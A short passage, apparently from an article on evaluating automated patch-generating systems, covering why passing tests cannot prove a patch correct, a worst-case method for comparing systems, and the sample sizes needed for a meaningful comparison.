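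More tests can't always settle which system is better, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right. Nafis therefore recommends calculating the difference between two systems assuming every unchecked patch is wrong. If that difference is zero, no amount of testing can decide between them. In his own work, 34.7 hours of testing failed to decide one such comparison, and rerunning the developer's fix settled it in 0.8 hours.

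The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 15%, it would need nearly 700 tasks per system, if the results are independent. Using the same tasks for every system could lower that number. Comparing reinforcement learning as a method would still require many training runs, because adding tasks can't make up for having only a few runs.
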